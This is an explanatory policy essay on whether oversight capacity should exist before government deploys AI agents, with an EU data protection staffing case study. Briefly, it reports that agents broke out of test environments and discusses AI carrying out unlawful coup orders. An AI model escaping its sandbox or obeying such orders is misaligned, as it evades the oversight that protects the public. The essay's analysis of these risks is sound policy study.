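# Should Oversight Capacity Exist Before Advanced AI Is Deployed in Government?

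## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Government agencies already use artificial intelligence (AI) to search patent records, look for suspicious tax filings and sort replies to public consultations. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency wants to go further and let an AI agent, a system that works through a task over many steps with little human direction, decide claims for disability support. A law in that country creates a supervisor for such systems, with power to demand records, inspect the agent and order the agency to stop using it. So far the supervisor consists of a director and two lawyers, none of whom could test the agent.

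On one view, the agency must wait because a functioning regulator should exist before any deployment in the public sector. A functioning regulator is a supervisory body that uses its powers in practice, rather than one that exists only in law. The country in the example has the necessary laws but no functioning regulator yet. People who favour waiting fear harm that nobody can catch, while critics point to the help that claimants go without in the meantime.

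Two milder proposals are easy to mistake for this one. The mildest requires only a law. For example, INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, says in the first of its principles on police face recognition that police must not use the technology unless a specific law authorises it and sets out the strict circumstances of use. INCLO's other principles add further conditions, but if a law were the only condition, the benefits agency could meet it right away.

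Under the other, the agency studies the risks before it starts. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal advisory body, pointed to Canada, where a directive has required such assessments since 2019 and attaches heavier duties to riskier systems. Karanicolas thought them useful, but found that they handle harms that are easy to predict and count better than unexpected ones, and that much depends on the spirit in which an agency carries them out. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, a manager under pressure to cut costs can turn the assessment into box-ticking, and an agency that has spent years and a large budget on a tool has reasons not to find fault with it. The article also gave the best argument for leaving the first assessment with the agency, which is that risk depends on workflow and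 procedure, and outsiders struggle to understand these. It therefore proposed that agencies assess the risks and a central, independent body review their assessments. That arrangement works only if the central body has the staff to review them.

### What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity is a supervisory body's practical ability to find, investigate and correct misuse or error. An outsider can check each of its components.

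| Component | What the body needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Authority over the agency and the use in question | Read the statute for exemptions, above all for police and security services |
| Powers | The right to demand records, inspect, order a halt and penalise | Look for orders the body has actually issued against a public agency |
| Independence | Freedom from instruction by the government it supervises | See who appoints and dismisses its head, who sets its budget, and how long seats stay empty |
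| Money | A budget in proportion to the work | Compare its accounts with the number of systems in use |
| Staff | People in post | Count filled posts rather than authorised ones, and ask the age of the oldest open case |
| Technical skill | People who can test a model | Give them a system with a known fault and see whether they find it |
| Access | Logs, test accounts, model versions and rights against the vendor | Pick a past decision and ask them to reconstruct it |

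A surplus in one row does little to make up for a gap in another. Engineers without access to logs, for example, have to rely on the vendor's marketing material. Just Security cites the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a body that fell short on several counts. The board assesses counterterrorism programmes and has a mixed record, partly because of a small budget, limited powers and persistent trouble finding a quorum.

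The checks in the table also pose a difficulty for the proposal. A new regulator has no record of orders or closed cases, so nobody can show that it works until it has something to supervise. Two ways around this are to run drills like those in the last two rows and to let the regulator start by supervising the automation that agencies already use.

Oversight capacity is narrower than state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A state may pay millions of pensions on time and still have no office that could tell whether its fraud model works.

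### Overseers inside and outside the agency

Most agencies already answer to somebody, which raises the question of why they need a regulator. The first checks are internal and come from managers, data protection officers and, in the US federal government, the chief AI officers whom a 2024 White House budget office memo told agencies to appoint. These people know the system best, but they work for the people who chose it.

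A national audit office is outside the agency. The US Government Accountability Office has the further advantage of sitting in the legislative branch, but Just Security doubted whether it has the authority to change what agencies do. An ombudsman handles individual complaints and in most countries can only recommend a remedy. Courts can bind a ministry, but only after somebody sues, and litigation is slow and expensive.

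Unlike all of these, a regulator has a standing mandate over a class of systems and its own powers. The most useful may be the own-initiative investigation, which it can open without waiting for a complaint. Claimants can't complain about a score that delayed their payment if they don't know the score exists.

Two kinds of regulator matter most for government AI in Europe. A data protection authority (DPA) is the independent public body that enforces a country's data protection law, including against other public bodies. In the EU that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, so DPAs have had time to build up a record. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks AI systems and can penalise breaches under the EU AI Act, a general AI statute of a kind the US and UK lack. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems,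 which are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists as seriously affecting safety or rights, such as deciding on benefits or asylum.

Several bodies, rather than one new body, could share the oversight required before deployment. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), allowed for a mixture of administrative, judicial and parliamentary overseers, including privacy authorities, anti-discrimination bodies and sector regulators, with a cross-sector AI regulator to keep their standards consistent. But when several bodies share oversight, each can assume that another is watching, so somebody has to establish which one would examine the benefits agent.

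### What advanced AI adds to older automation

Agencies have automated decisions for decades. A typical older system applied fixed rules or a statistical score fitted once to past cases. An inspector could examine the system and expect it to work the same way the following year. "Advanced AI" here means systems with features that make the findings of such an inspection become outdated.

A general-purpose model can draft a letter, summarise a medical file or recommend a refusal, depending on its instructions. An office that bought it for letters can start using it for refusals without a new purchase, and so without any event that would alert a supervisor. An agent that decides a claim may request records, extract figures from them, apply the rules, update a database and send the result. A misread figure at the start can produce a refusal letter that looks sound, and an overseer needs the log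 of every step to find the error. Vendors also replace models often, sometimes several times during one contract, and a test of the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Overseers therefore have to supervise such a system continuously, which makes staff and access matter more than they did for a fixed formula.

The best-documented government uses so far are modest. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* described Consult, a tool in the UK government's Humphrey suite, which sorts consultation responses with GPT-4o, a 2024 model OpenAI has since superseded. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, launched USAi, a platform where staff can try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. San Francisco's city government uses Microsoft Copilot for administrative work. These tools help with office work and do not refuse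 disability claims on their own, but they make general-purpose models available to the people who decide such claims.

Whether a system counts as "advanced" should not determine whether a precondition covers it, because a crude fraud score can do more damage than a sophisticated writing assistant. Karanicolas argued for a loose definition of AI, saying that governance should follow impact and that the real concern is software taking over human judgment.

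### Three versions of the precondition

Every version of the proposal assumes that sequencing, the order in which institutions or reforms are introduced, affects the result. The order matters if a regulator that arrives two years late cannot put everything right, and there are two reasons to doubt that it could.

The first concerns detection lag, the time between a system starting to cause harm and an overseer establishing that it does. The number of people harmed in that time is roughly the monthly caseload, times the share of decisions that the system gets wrong and a caseworker would have got right, times the lag in months. With invented figures of 10,000 claims a month, a 2 per cent share and an 18-month lag, 3,600 people receive a wrong decision before anyone establishes the fault. If a regulator finds the fault in three months, the number falls to 600. This estimate leaves out the errors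 that caseworkers would have made and the system avoids. If those outnumber the errors the system adds, delaying deployment harms more people than it protects.

A system becomes entrenched when withdrawing it becomes costly or politically hard. Sunk costs and pricing both contribute. Privacy International noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their services to the US government for as little as $1, and argued that a vendor who enters this way becomes hard to replace, particularly once an agency relies on its proprietary features. A regulator established after deployment may therefore find a fault but be unable to get the system switched off.

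Under a strict precondition, no covered system may be used until a functioning regulator exists. A tiered precondition applies that rule only to uses with serious or hard-to-reverse effects on people. Parallel building means deploying systems while setting up the regulator. How much these three approaches differ depends on what the system is used for.

A strict precondition covering all AI would make civil servants wait for a regulator before they could use an office drafting tool like San Francisco's to tidy their emails. The wait would bring a small benefit. A person already reads each draft and can correct it, but Privacy International asked what happens to the personal data in those emails and how long the vendor keeps it. A tiered rule would allow the tool, as would parallel building. But somebody may later ask the same tool to summarise the evidence in a disability claim, and it would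 still be exempt unless the tiered rule applies to uses rather than products.

A benefit-fraud score ranks claimants by how likely they are to be cheating, so that investigators know where to look. The strict precondition would delay its use until oversight capacity exists, and so would the tiered one if those who draw the tiers count the score as serious. An agency will be tempted to argue that it isn't serious, because the score only selects cases and an official decides. Karanicolas found that defence unsatisfactory, since human review of automated output is not always meaningful. Under parallel building, the agency starts using the score now and can reduce the risk by keeping full logs for the regulator to re-examine. Claimants whose payments stop in the meantime bear the harm from the delay in oversight.

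Police face recognition is the clearest case for waiting, because a wrongful arrest cannot be undone. Here too, the strict and tiered rules both require the police to wait, while parallel building lets them go ahead. But meeting the precondition would not by itself settle whether the police should use face recognition, because the software could still misidentify people even with a well-staffed regulator in place. The police could then ask for permission, but no one would have to grant it.

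The strict and tiered versions differ only on the drafting tool, where the public has the least at stake. The main choice is therefore whether oversight of the score and the cameras must exist before they are deployed, as the tiered version requires, or can be built alongside them. Under the tiered version, it matters a great deal who assigns systems to tiers, because an agency that classifies its own systems has an interest in placing them in a lower tier.

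### The UN human rights office's call for a moratorium

The best-known early statement of the idea came in September 2021 from Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. "We cannot afford to continue playing catch-up regarding AI," she said, according to CyberScoop, objecting that governments allowed its use with little or no oversight and dealt with the consequences afterwards. In a report that month, OHCHR recommended that states ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. It also called for a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that carry a high risk to human rights "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place".

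The conditions varied with the technology. The moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as live face recognition, was to last at least until the authorities responsible could show that the systems complied with privacy standards and had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. OHCHR also told states to avoid systems that seriously affect rights and that nobody can meaningfully audit, and not to use AI in public services where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks.

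None of this explicitly requires deployment to wait for a regulator. "Safeguards" is a broader term, and a government could claim to have met it with a law and an impact assessment. But OHCHR described data privacy law, enforced by independent authorities, as "an essential prerequisite" for protecting privacy where AI is in use, and said that oversight bodies need effective powers and adequate resources. Together, these passages come close to a tiered precondition for deployment.

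Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk, has kept the idea of suspension but has not always set the same condition for it. AUDRi's *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Call* (2023), from a digital rights alliance, restated Türk's position that AI which cannot operate in compliance with human rights law must be "banned or suspended" until safeguards exist. This seems narrower than the 2021 text, under which high risk was enough to justify suspension, without proof that a system could not comply. In November 2025, according to UN News (2025), Türk said that rules, safeguards and independent oversight must keep pace with innovation, which fits building oversight alongside deployment at least as well as it fits a moratorium.

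In June 2026 the office returned to the state's own use of AI in a new report to the Human Rights Council, summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The report advised states not to deploy systems whose risks they cannot effectively mitigate, and named welfare administration, law enforcement and border management among the sensitive areas. The office also wanted public registers of government AI, independent audits, and supervisors with investigative and enforcement powers. Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi* reported that, at a summit in Geneva the following month, Türk contrasted the years of trials and regulatory review that a new medicine goes through with the way developers release AI. Medicines need approval before use, so the comparison suggests that oversight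 should come before deployment.

By September Türk was focusing on the companies that build the most capable models, after OpenAI and other developers disclosed that agents had broken out of their test environments. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reported a call for agreed red lines and "cast-iron guarantees" on safety. A week later, in an open letter covered by Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and asked the countries that host these companies to require incident reports, verify what the models can do and mandate human rights due diligence. Those demands concern developers, and the June advice is more relevant to a ministry that buys an agent to work on benefit claims. Its test is whether the state can mitigate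 the risks, and someone outside the ministry needs the skill to judge that.

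## Arguments for and against waiting

The simplest reason to want a regulator first is that people who claim benefits can't switch agencies. Someone who needs disability support has only one agency to apply to, and if that agency hands its claims to an AI agent, the claimant must accept the arrangement or go without the money. A bank has some incentive to treat its customers well, because those who distrust its chatbot can move to another bank. A benefits agency doesn't risk losing claimants this way, so protecting them falls entirely to someone outside the agency.

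Critics reply that claimants can't opt out of a slow human office either. Governments could also let claimants opt out of AI. Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, noted that President Biden's since-revoked 2023 executive order on AI called for letting people do so. Pahlka thought this absurd for the Postal Service, which has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. An opt-out makes more sense for a disability claim, but it protects only claimants who know enough about the agent to refuse it, and they may wait longer for a caseworker.

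### The case for waiting

Software also spreads a mistake more widely than a person does. Suppose an office has 200 caseworkers and one of them misreads a certain medical form. About one in 200 of the claims with that form goes wrong, and a claimant who applies again will probably get a different caseworker. If a single AI agent handles all the claims and misreads the form, it gets every one of them wrong, including the second applications. Uniform mistakes are easier to repair once somebody has found them, since engineers can correct one agent faster than a manager can retrain a whole office. But a claimant who is refused cannot see that thousands of others were refused for the same reason, so this advantage depends on having someone who looks at the decisions together.

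By then the agency may be unable to do without the system, partly because of low introductory prices and proprietary features, and partly because people have come to rely on it. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, considered both decisions justified but pointed out that many users suffered emotional distress as a result. A check before launch would have spared the regulator from choosing between leaving an unlawful product running and hurting people who depended on it.

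Dependence on AI can be greater in government, because an agency that has laid off its caseworkers has nobody to decide claims when it switches the AI agent off. The agency could guard against this without waiting for a regulator, by keeping enough caseworkers to take the work back and including an exit clause in the vendor's contract. But these precautions are expensive, and an agency that automates to save on salaries will be tempted to skip them.

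Deployment may also change a government's attitude to the regulator. Beforehand, a minister who wants the agent has a reason to fund the regulator that the law requires. Afterwards, the regulator can only bring the minister bad news, such as a fault that is expensive to fix, and its budget is easy to cut. Even *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), which urges the US government to adopt AI sooner, accepts that growing reliance on AI may weaken the government's oversight of AI companies.

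However, scandals can revive public support for oversight. The US Congress passed its main law on foreign intelligence surveillance in 1978, after a Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee had exposed abuses by the intelligence services. But a regulator funded in response to a scandal comes too late to prevent the harm. Requiring a regulator before deployment also gives ministers an imperfect incentive, because a minister in a hurry would accept one that looks adequate and finds nothing. The requirement achieves little if the minister also gets to certify that the regulator works.

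The most serious argument for waiting concerns unlawful orders. A leader who wants to spy on opponents or stay in office after losing an election needs officials and soldiers to do the work, and some of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI able to do this work could free a leader from needing their cooperation. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave the example of South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. On this view, a government that replaces such people with AI removes a safeguard and should have another in place first. Making the AI reliable would not be enough, because a system that reliably obeys someone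 staging a coup is as dangerous as an unreliable one.

A regulator would be a weak defence against a coup, though, since a leader prepared to break the constitution can also dismiss the regulator's head. Many regulators also have no authority over the armed forces and intelligence services, where the danger is greatest. Forethought also suggested training government AI systems to follow the law rather than just their instructions, but acknowledged open questions, such as which laws an AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action breaks them.

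The argument is stronger for a benefits agency. If a ministry quietly told 200 caseworkers to reject a certain group of claimants, one of them would probably talk. If an AI agent handled the claims instead, the only trace might be a changed line in its instructions, and a regulator with access to the logs is one of the few outsiders who could find it.

### Approval before use

Governments that deploy AI without a regulator often rely instead on an official who reviews the software's recommendations. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for this kind of human oversight and concluded that people can't do what the policies require. For example, judges who overrode risk scores often made outcomes worse. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility.

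Green wanted institutions to take over the job of overseeing government algorithms, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Like a precondition, this proposal applies before deployment, but it doesn't require a standing regulator because a legislature or council could give the approval. That makes it easier to adopt in a country with no regulator, but elected members may lack the skill to find flaws in an agency's justification, and a single approval goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. Green's evidence still weakens a common argument against waiting, that an official will catch the mistakes. If reviewers can't reliably catch errors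 one case at a time, somebody has to study the decisions in bulk.

Malgieri and Pasquale proposed a licensing regime in which a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider demonstrates that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They argued that the alternatives are weak because regulators who act after the event are short of staff and face companies with far more resources, lawsuits take years, and a large company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

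The change in the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody knows whether a benefits agent discriminates, it keeps running when a regulator has to prove discrimination, but stays off if a licensing office must first be convinced that it doesn't discriminate. A licensing office can also allow some uses of a technology and refuse others. Malgieri and Pasquale thought that building a specialised database of terrorists' faces might be reasonable, but that no rational government would license face recognition to ticket speeding drivers or look for benefit fraud.

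Their proposal was aimed mainly at companies, and some of its details fit government poorly. It would start with the largest firms' most troubling practices and extend the rules gradually, perhaps beginning with systems that affect more than a million people. A regional benefits agency's system could affect fewer people than that and still determine whether thousands can pay their rent. The proposal might also let older applications keep running as if licensed, which would exempt the fraud scores that agencies already use.

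Licensing also needs an office to read the applications. Malgieri and Pasquale agreed with critics who doubted that Europe's technical standards bodies, which have a large role under the EU AI Act, were equipped to judge civil rights questions. But they argued that until better bodies exist, licensing may have to start in institutions that will need to adapt to the role. The licensing office would therefore build its capacity while already issuing licences. Unlike in ordinary parallel building, a system would stay switched off if nobody had time to read its application.

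### The case against waiting

Keeping a good system switched off harms people too. If the agent would have decided claims correctly in days rather than months, every month of delay leaves disabled people without money they need, and few of them have savings. Pahlka added a political harm, citing the political scientist Joe Soss, who found that taking part in means-tested benefit programmes made people less likely to vote. Soss attributed this to claimants judging government as a whole by how the welfare office treats them.

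People who favour waiting can answer that these benefits depend on the agent working, which nobody has yet established, and that the agency could shorten its queue by hiring. Hiring is a real alternative only for an agency with money and applicants.

Pahlka's main objection was to the way large bureaucracies apply rules. US law on federal information security gives agencies about 300 security controls to choose from, and a competent team should pick those that suit its software. In practice, according to Pahlka, teams routinely have to implement all 300. Managers at several levels must sign off on a launch, and most of them can't tell which controls matter. Compliance officers get blamed for leaving a control out, but not for adding months of delay. Pahlka called this the "cascade of rigidity", in which each level makes the rule stricter before passing it down. Time spent on irrelevant controls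 comes partly out of testing, so the software may end up less secure.

Something similar could happen to a precondition. A legislature might require a functioning regulator only for serious uses, and a nervous legal department might then apply the requirement to everything. Pahlka described a health official who, having heard that AI was risky, told researchers that programmes submitting data could not use "algorithms", a word that covers ordinary arithmetic procedures, though somebody eventually corrected the mistake. Public consultation could cause longer delays. US agencies take four years on average to make a rule through notice and comment, and Pahlka thought that such a long wait for AI would be "a death sentence", because the technology would be out of date within months. Scholars of state-building have a related worry about demanding too much of weak institutions too early.

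Pahlka did not oppose constraints as such, but argued that safe use depends far more on an agency's competence than on its rules, and that government technologists are already outnumbered by lawyers, compliance officers and overseers who stop things by default. A regulator staffed only with more such people would deserve that criticism. One with good engineers could help, because they could tell an agency which of the 300 controls to ignore. But the agency needs those engineers too, and in a country with few of them, each one who joins the regulator leaves one fewer to build the system properly.

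Vaintrob was more concerned about waiting that ends suddenly, arguing that pressure to automate will grow and that a crisis may eventually force agencies to adopt AI in a hurry. Agencies that had used it for years would have trained staff and tested safeguards, while the others would have to cut corners. Vaintrob also expected agencies to drop burdensome safety rules when they lack the capacity to comply, especially in a crisis, when the rules matter most. If so, a strict precondition could hold for several quiet years and then collapse before the regulator had inspected anything.

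*The AI Adoption Gap* described a US government falling behind the private sector, where job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as those in the public sector. A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had accelerated, although a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it. A sudden rush to adopt AI is therefore less likely in those agencies than in the many smaller ones, which also have less expertise to cope with it. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, objected that *The AI Adoption Gap* said too little about the dangers of faster adoption, including government dependence on AI. Vaintrob did discuss some of these dangers, such as the risk that whoever controls a government's AI could lock in its behaviour, and recommended testing AI before deploying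 it in high-stakes areas. This recommendation is compatible with a tiered precondition, provided the government uses the wait to build the regulator.

Regulators also need to learn by examining systems. Staff who have never seen a benefits agent fail won't know where to look for problems. They could practise on older automation and also study an agent in a shadow trial, where it processes real claims but caseworkers make the actual decisions. This shows how often the agent disagrees with caseworkers without anyone losing a payment, but not whether caseworkers will still check its work after relying on it for a year. Only real use can show that, so requiring oversight capacity before any deployment, even a small and closely watched one, would leave the regulator ignorant of an important risk.

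If no system may run until the regulator functions, a finance minister who dislikes the project can stop it by leaving the regulator's posts empty, without having to defend the decision in parliament. Licence fees, which Malgieri and Pasquale suggested as a way to fund regulators, would reduce this power. Automatic approval when the regulator misses a deadline would also reduce it, but would give a minister who likes the project a reason to underfund the regulator. An independent budget, fixed for several years, deals with both problems better than a deadline does.

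Others ask why AI should face a condition that human officials never did. Caseworkers make mistakes, favour some applicants over others and seldom fully record their reasons, and few countries have a regulator who samples their decisions. Forethought argued that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. If so, replacing caseworkers could make government easier to supervise. This is a good reason to keep logs from the first day, but the logs help claimants only if somebody outside the agency has the right and the skill to examine them.

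Courts and audit offices, which already have staff and independence, might also be enough. A disabled claimant can usually appeal a refusal, and a tribunal that overturns half of an agent's refusals has detected a fault without any new body. But a tribunal decides whether a refusal was wrong, not why the agent made it, and auditors usually can't order a system to be suspended. Together, they could do much of a regulator's job if auditors could read the agent's logs and a court could suspend the system based on their findings. In a country with this arrangement, requiring a new regulator would only delay deployment.

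Finally, a regulator that meets the condition may not keep meeting it. It may be able to test this year's agent but not the next model, so certifying the regulator once would prove little after the vendor's second or third upgrade. One solution is to repeat the test, for example by giving the regulator's staff a system with a hidden fault every year and suspending new deployments if they fail to find it. But the minister who sets the regulator's budget could then block new systems in any year by cutting it. A rule that also switched off existing systems would be harsher, because claimants could lose a service they depend on if a few of the regulator's key engineers resigned.

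### The Collingridge dilemma

Many of these arguments reflect a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young, governments can control it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his account of the other half of the problem: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Critics of waiting rely on the first half when they say that regulators learn from real systems, while supporters rely on the second when they warn that agencies become dependent on those systems.

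A precondition offers a partial way out because it doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. Legislators need only expect that something may go wrong and make sure in advance that somebody can find it and has the power to intervene. Collingridge's own remedies were similar and, according to Genus and Stirling, included keeping options open, choosing technology that tolerates mistakes, and managing entrenchment. Collingridge also preferred many small units to a few large ones, because a society that depends on a few large ones has fewer alternatives when one proves faulty. For a benefits ministry, this would mean starting the agent in one district, keeping caseworkers in the others, and avoiding a contract that ties the whole country to one vendor. None of these steps needs a regulator, but somebody must still notice if the district is getting bad results.

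The dilemma has also been less severe in practice than it sounds. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that rich democracies had controlled many risks well. Often the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and reduced their emissions afterwards. Parson warned that acting late counts as success only if the environment can withstand the harm without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where a single accident can be catastrophic, operators instead built precaution into equipment, procedures and training.

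The risks that societies manage badly include those that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and those that come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that description closely. However, an AI agent that handles benefits claims is one specific use of it, and some of the harm it can do is familiar, such as wrongly refusing a claim. The agency can pay the claimant arrears, though not always in time to prevent an eviction. Parson's cases therefore give more support to adding oversight after deployment for payment errors than for wrongful arrests.

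### A worked example

How long to wait also depends on quantities that an agency could try to estimate. Take invented figures in millions of euros. With probability *p* a system has a serious fault, and it then does harm *h* a year until somebody finds the fault. If the system is sound, it yields a benefit *b* a year. Waiting *w* years for a regulator reduces the detection lag from *t*N years to *t*R years. Waiting is better when

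*p* · *h* · (*t*N − *t*R) > (1 − *p*) · *b* · *w*

Deciding whether to wait means comparing the expected harm that faster detection would prevent with the expected benefit that people would miss during the wait.

Suppose an agency is considering a system that would do 500 units of harm a year if faulty and yield 60 units of benefit a year if sound. A regulator would take two years to set up and would then find a fault within one year of deployment. Without a regulator, the fault would come to light after five years, perhaps through journalists or a court case. If the chance of a fault is 10 per cent, waiting prevents 0.1 × 500 × 4 = 200 units of harm and loses 0.9 × 60 × 2 = 108 units of benefit, so the agency should wait. If the chance is 5 per cent, the figures are 100 and 114, so it should deploy. The answer changes at about 5.7 per cent, but nobody can estimate the chance of a serious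 fault in a new system that precisely.

Waiting prevents less harm when the alternative is for the agency to deploy now while oversight capacity is being built. If the regulator starts work in year 2 and finds the fault in year 3, waiting prevents two years of harm instead of four.

| Situation | Harm prevented by waiting | Benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance of a fault, no regulator if the agency deploys now | 200 | 108 | Wait |
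| 5 per cent chance of a fault, no regulator if the agency deploys now | 100 | 114 | Deploy |
| 10 per cent chance of a fault, regulator built in parallel | 100 | 108 | Deploy |

The last result is close, and it assumes that the regulator opens on time. Suppose the probability of that is *q*, and that otherwise the fault again lasts five years. The expected lag is then 5 − 2*q* years, and waiting prevents harm of 200 − 100*q*, which exceeds 108 whenever *q* is below 0.92. On these figures, a government should build in parallel only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that its regulator will open on time.

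The calculation assumes the system is long-lived, so that waiting removes two years of benefit and a fault has time to do its full damage. It doesn't discount the future. Discounting would slightly favour deployment in the first case, since the benefits lost come early and some of the harm prevented comes later. The calculation also sums benefits and harms regardless of who gains or loses. Someone who thinks that quick payments to many people can't make up for wrongly cutting off a few will want a higher figure for harm.

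It also assumes that the agency withdraws a faulty system as soon as the regulator finds the fault. If dependence on the agent delays withdrawal by just two months, the 100 in the last row rises to slightly over 108 and waiting becomes the better choice. The argument that regulators learn from real systems favours deploying. If a regulator with nothing to practise on takes three years to find a fault instead of one, the 200 in the first row falls to 100, and the agency should deploy.

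The remaining assumption is that a regulator is sure to arrive if the agency waits. If it might not, a strict precondition is much riskier, because the system might never run. Over 20 years, with a 10 per cent chance of a fault, deploying without a regulator is worth 830 on average. Waiting is worth 922 if the regulator opens after two years, and nothing if it never does. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of getting a regulator is above 90 per cent, even if deploying now means never having one. If the chance is the same whether the agency waits or deploys while the regulator is being set up, deploying is better however high that chance is. On these figures, waiting is better only if it makes the regulator more likely to appear, as it would if ministers who want the system had to fund the regulator first.

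A time limit makes waiting less risky. If the agency may deploy after two years whether or not the regulator has opened, waiting needs only a 54 per cent chance of success to be better than deploying with no regulator expected. But a minister who knows that the rule will lapse can let the two years pass without hiring anyone.

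## Staffing, backlogs and fines at data protection authorities

A legislature might write a duty to fund the regulator into the law, to stop a minister from defeating a deadline by hiring nobody. The EU did this for its data protection authorities. Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires every member state to give its authority the "human, technical and financial resources" it needs to do its work. States had two years to prepare, because the EU adopted the law in 2016 and it began to apply in 2018.

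Data protection authorities (DPAs) are the nearest precedent for a regulator of government AI. They supervise ministries as well as companies, and any system that decides disability claims uses personal data. Since 2018 they have had stronger powers to investigate, ban processing and impose fines. The comparison isn't exact, because DPAs already existed under a 1995 directive, so the GDPR enlarged existing offices, and the databases they supervise had been running for years. Their history is therefore closest to building oversight in parallel with deployment. The conditions were fairly favourable, since an authority that already has staff, premises and a legal claim on the budget should cope better than a new one with only a few staff.

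The same law gave DPAs a heavy workload. Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data can complain to a DPA, which must handle the complaint within a reasonable time. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court. Lawyers disagree about how much work each complaint requires. Access Now (2022), a digital rights organisation, noted that authorities must investigate complaints only "to the extent appropriate". Ireland's authority read its duty as leaving room for choice. noyb (2022), an Austrian group that files complaints across Europe, replied that authorities may not "pick and choose", because people would then have a fundamental right they couldn't enforce.

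*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal analysis written around the time the law took effect and posted later, predicted that the law's new tasks would burden data protection authorities and reduce enforcement. It called this a silver lining for businesses.

### What staff told the EU's rights agency

*GDPR in practice* (2024), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), is the fullest account from inside the authorities. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the agency held 70 interviews at authorities in all 27 member states. At most authorities, it spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and another responsible for complaints, investigations or sanctions. Interviewees from only six countries thought their authority had enough staff for its mandatory tasks.

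Most of the pressure came from complaints. A staff member at one authority said that complaints had risen by 80 per cent in two years and would probably pass 20,000 that year. Interviewees at two authorities admitted that they could not deal with every complaint, although the law requires them to. Many authorities put complaints first and gave whatever time was left to advice, public information and own-initiative investigations.

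Handling complaints first does little for claimants who don't know that a score has delayed their payment. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned that the lack of own-initiative investigations, which regulators open without a complaint, appeared to weaken independent oversight of public bodies. Lawmakers who want a regulator for government AI could reserve some of its posts for these investigations, so that a rise in complaints can't take up all of its staff's time.

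Interviewees in almost ten countries also said their authorities had too few technical experts, and one authority had only two. At least eight authorities trained specialists who then left for better pay in the private sector. Some had to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists.

These gaps limit what an inspection can find. One official told FRA that staff lacked the skill to copy a server during an unannounced visit and check what was on it. Authorities without such skills depend on what the organisation under investigation chooses to hand over. Authorities in two countries could not afford to inspect far from the capital. One sent notaries instead, but an interviewee said their visits were often useless and staff had to go anyway. Several interviewees said DPAs were mostly unprepared to supervise new technologies such as AI. An unprepared authority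 would struggle to find a fault planted in an AI benefits agent.

Article 36 of the GDPR also sets a precondition. An organisation must consult the DPA before processing personal data if its impact assessment shows a high risk. Authorities told FRA that they received very few requests for consultation. Some public bodies started using personal data without consulting the authority, out of fear or distrust. An interviewee said that public bodies in one country asked for advice no more than two or three times a year because they feared the answer. The organisation that wants the system also carries out the assessment that determines whether it must consult, much as an agency might choose its own tier under a tiered precondition.

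A ministry can limit a data protection authority through its budget. In most countries the authority submits its budget request to the justice ministry or another ministry, which may be able to reduce the total. In one country that ministry also ran large databases of sensitive personal data, and a few interviewees worried that an authority in that position would seem to have a conflict of interest if it didn't investigate. Two authorities waited about two years for their annual allocations. Even so, most interviewees said that their authority worked independently of government and parliament.

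### Staff, budgets and waiting times

The authorities also report figures through their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, which in December 2023 published budget changes for 28 national authorities between 2020 and 2024 (EDPB 2023). The changes ranged from a 15 per cent cut in Greece to a 130 per cent increase in Cyprus, and half of the authorities gained less than 38 per cent, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, Ireland's staff rose from 145 to 260, and the combined staff of Germany's federal and regional authorities rose from 912 to 1,095. The Czech authority's staff fell from 109 to 108.

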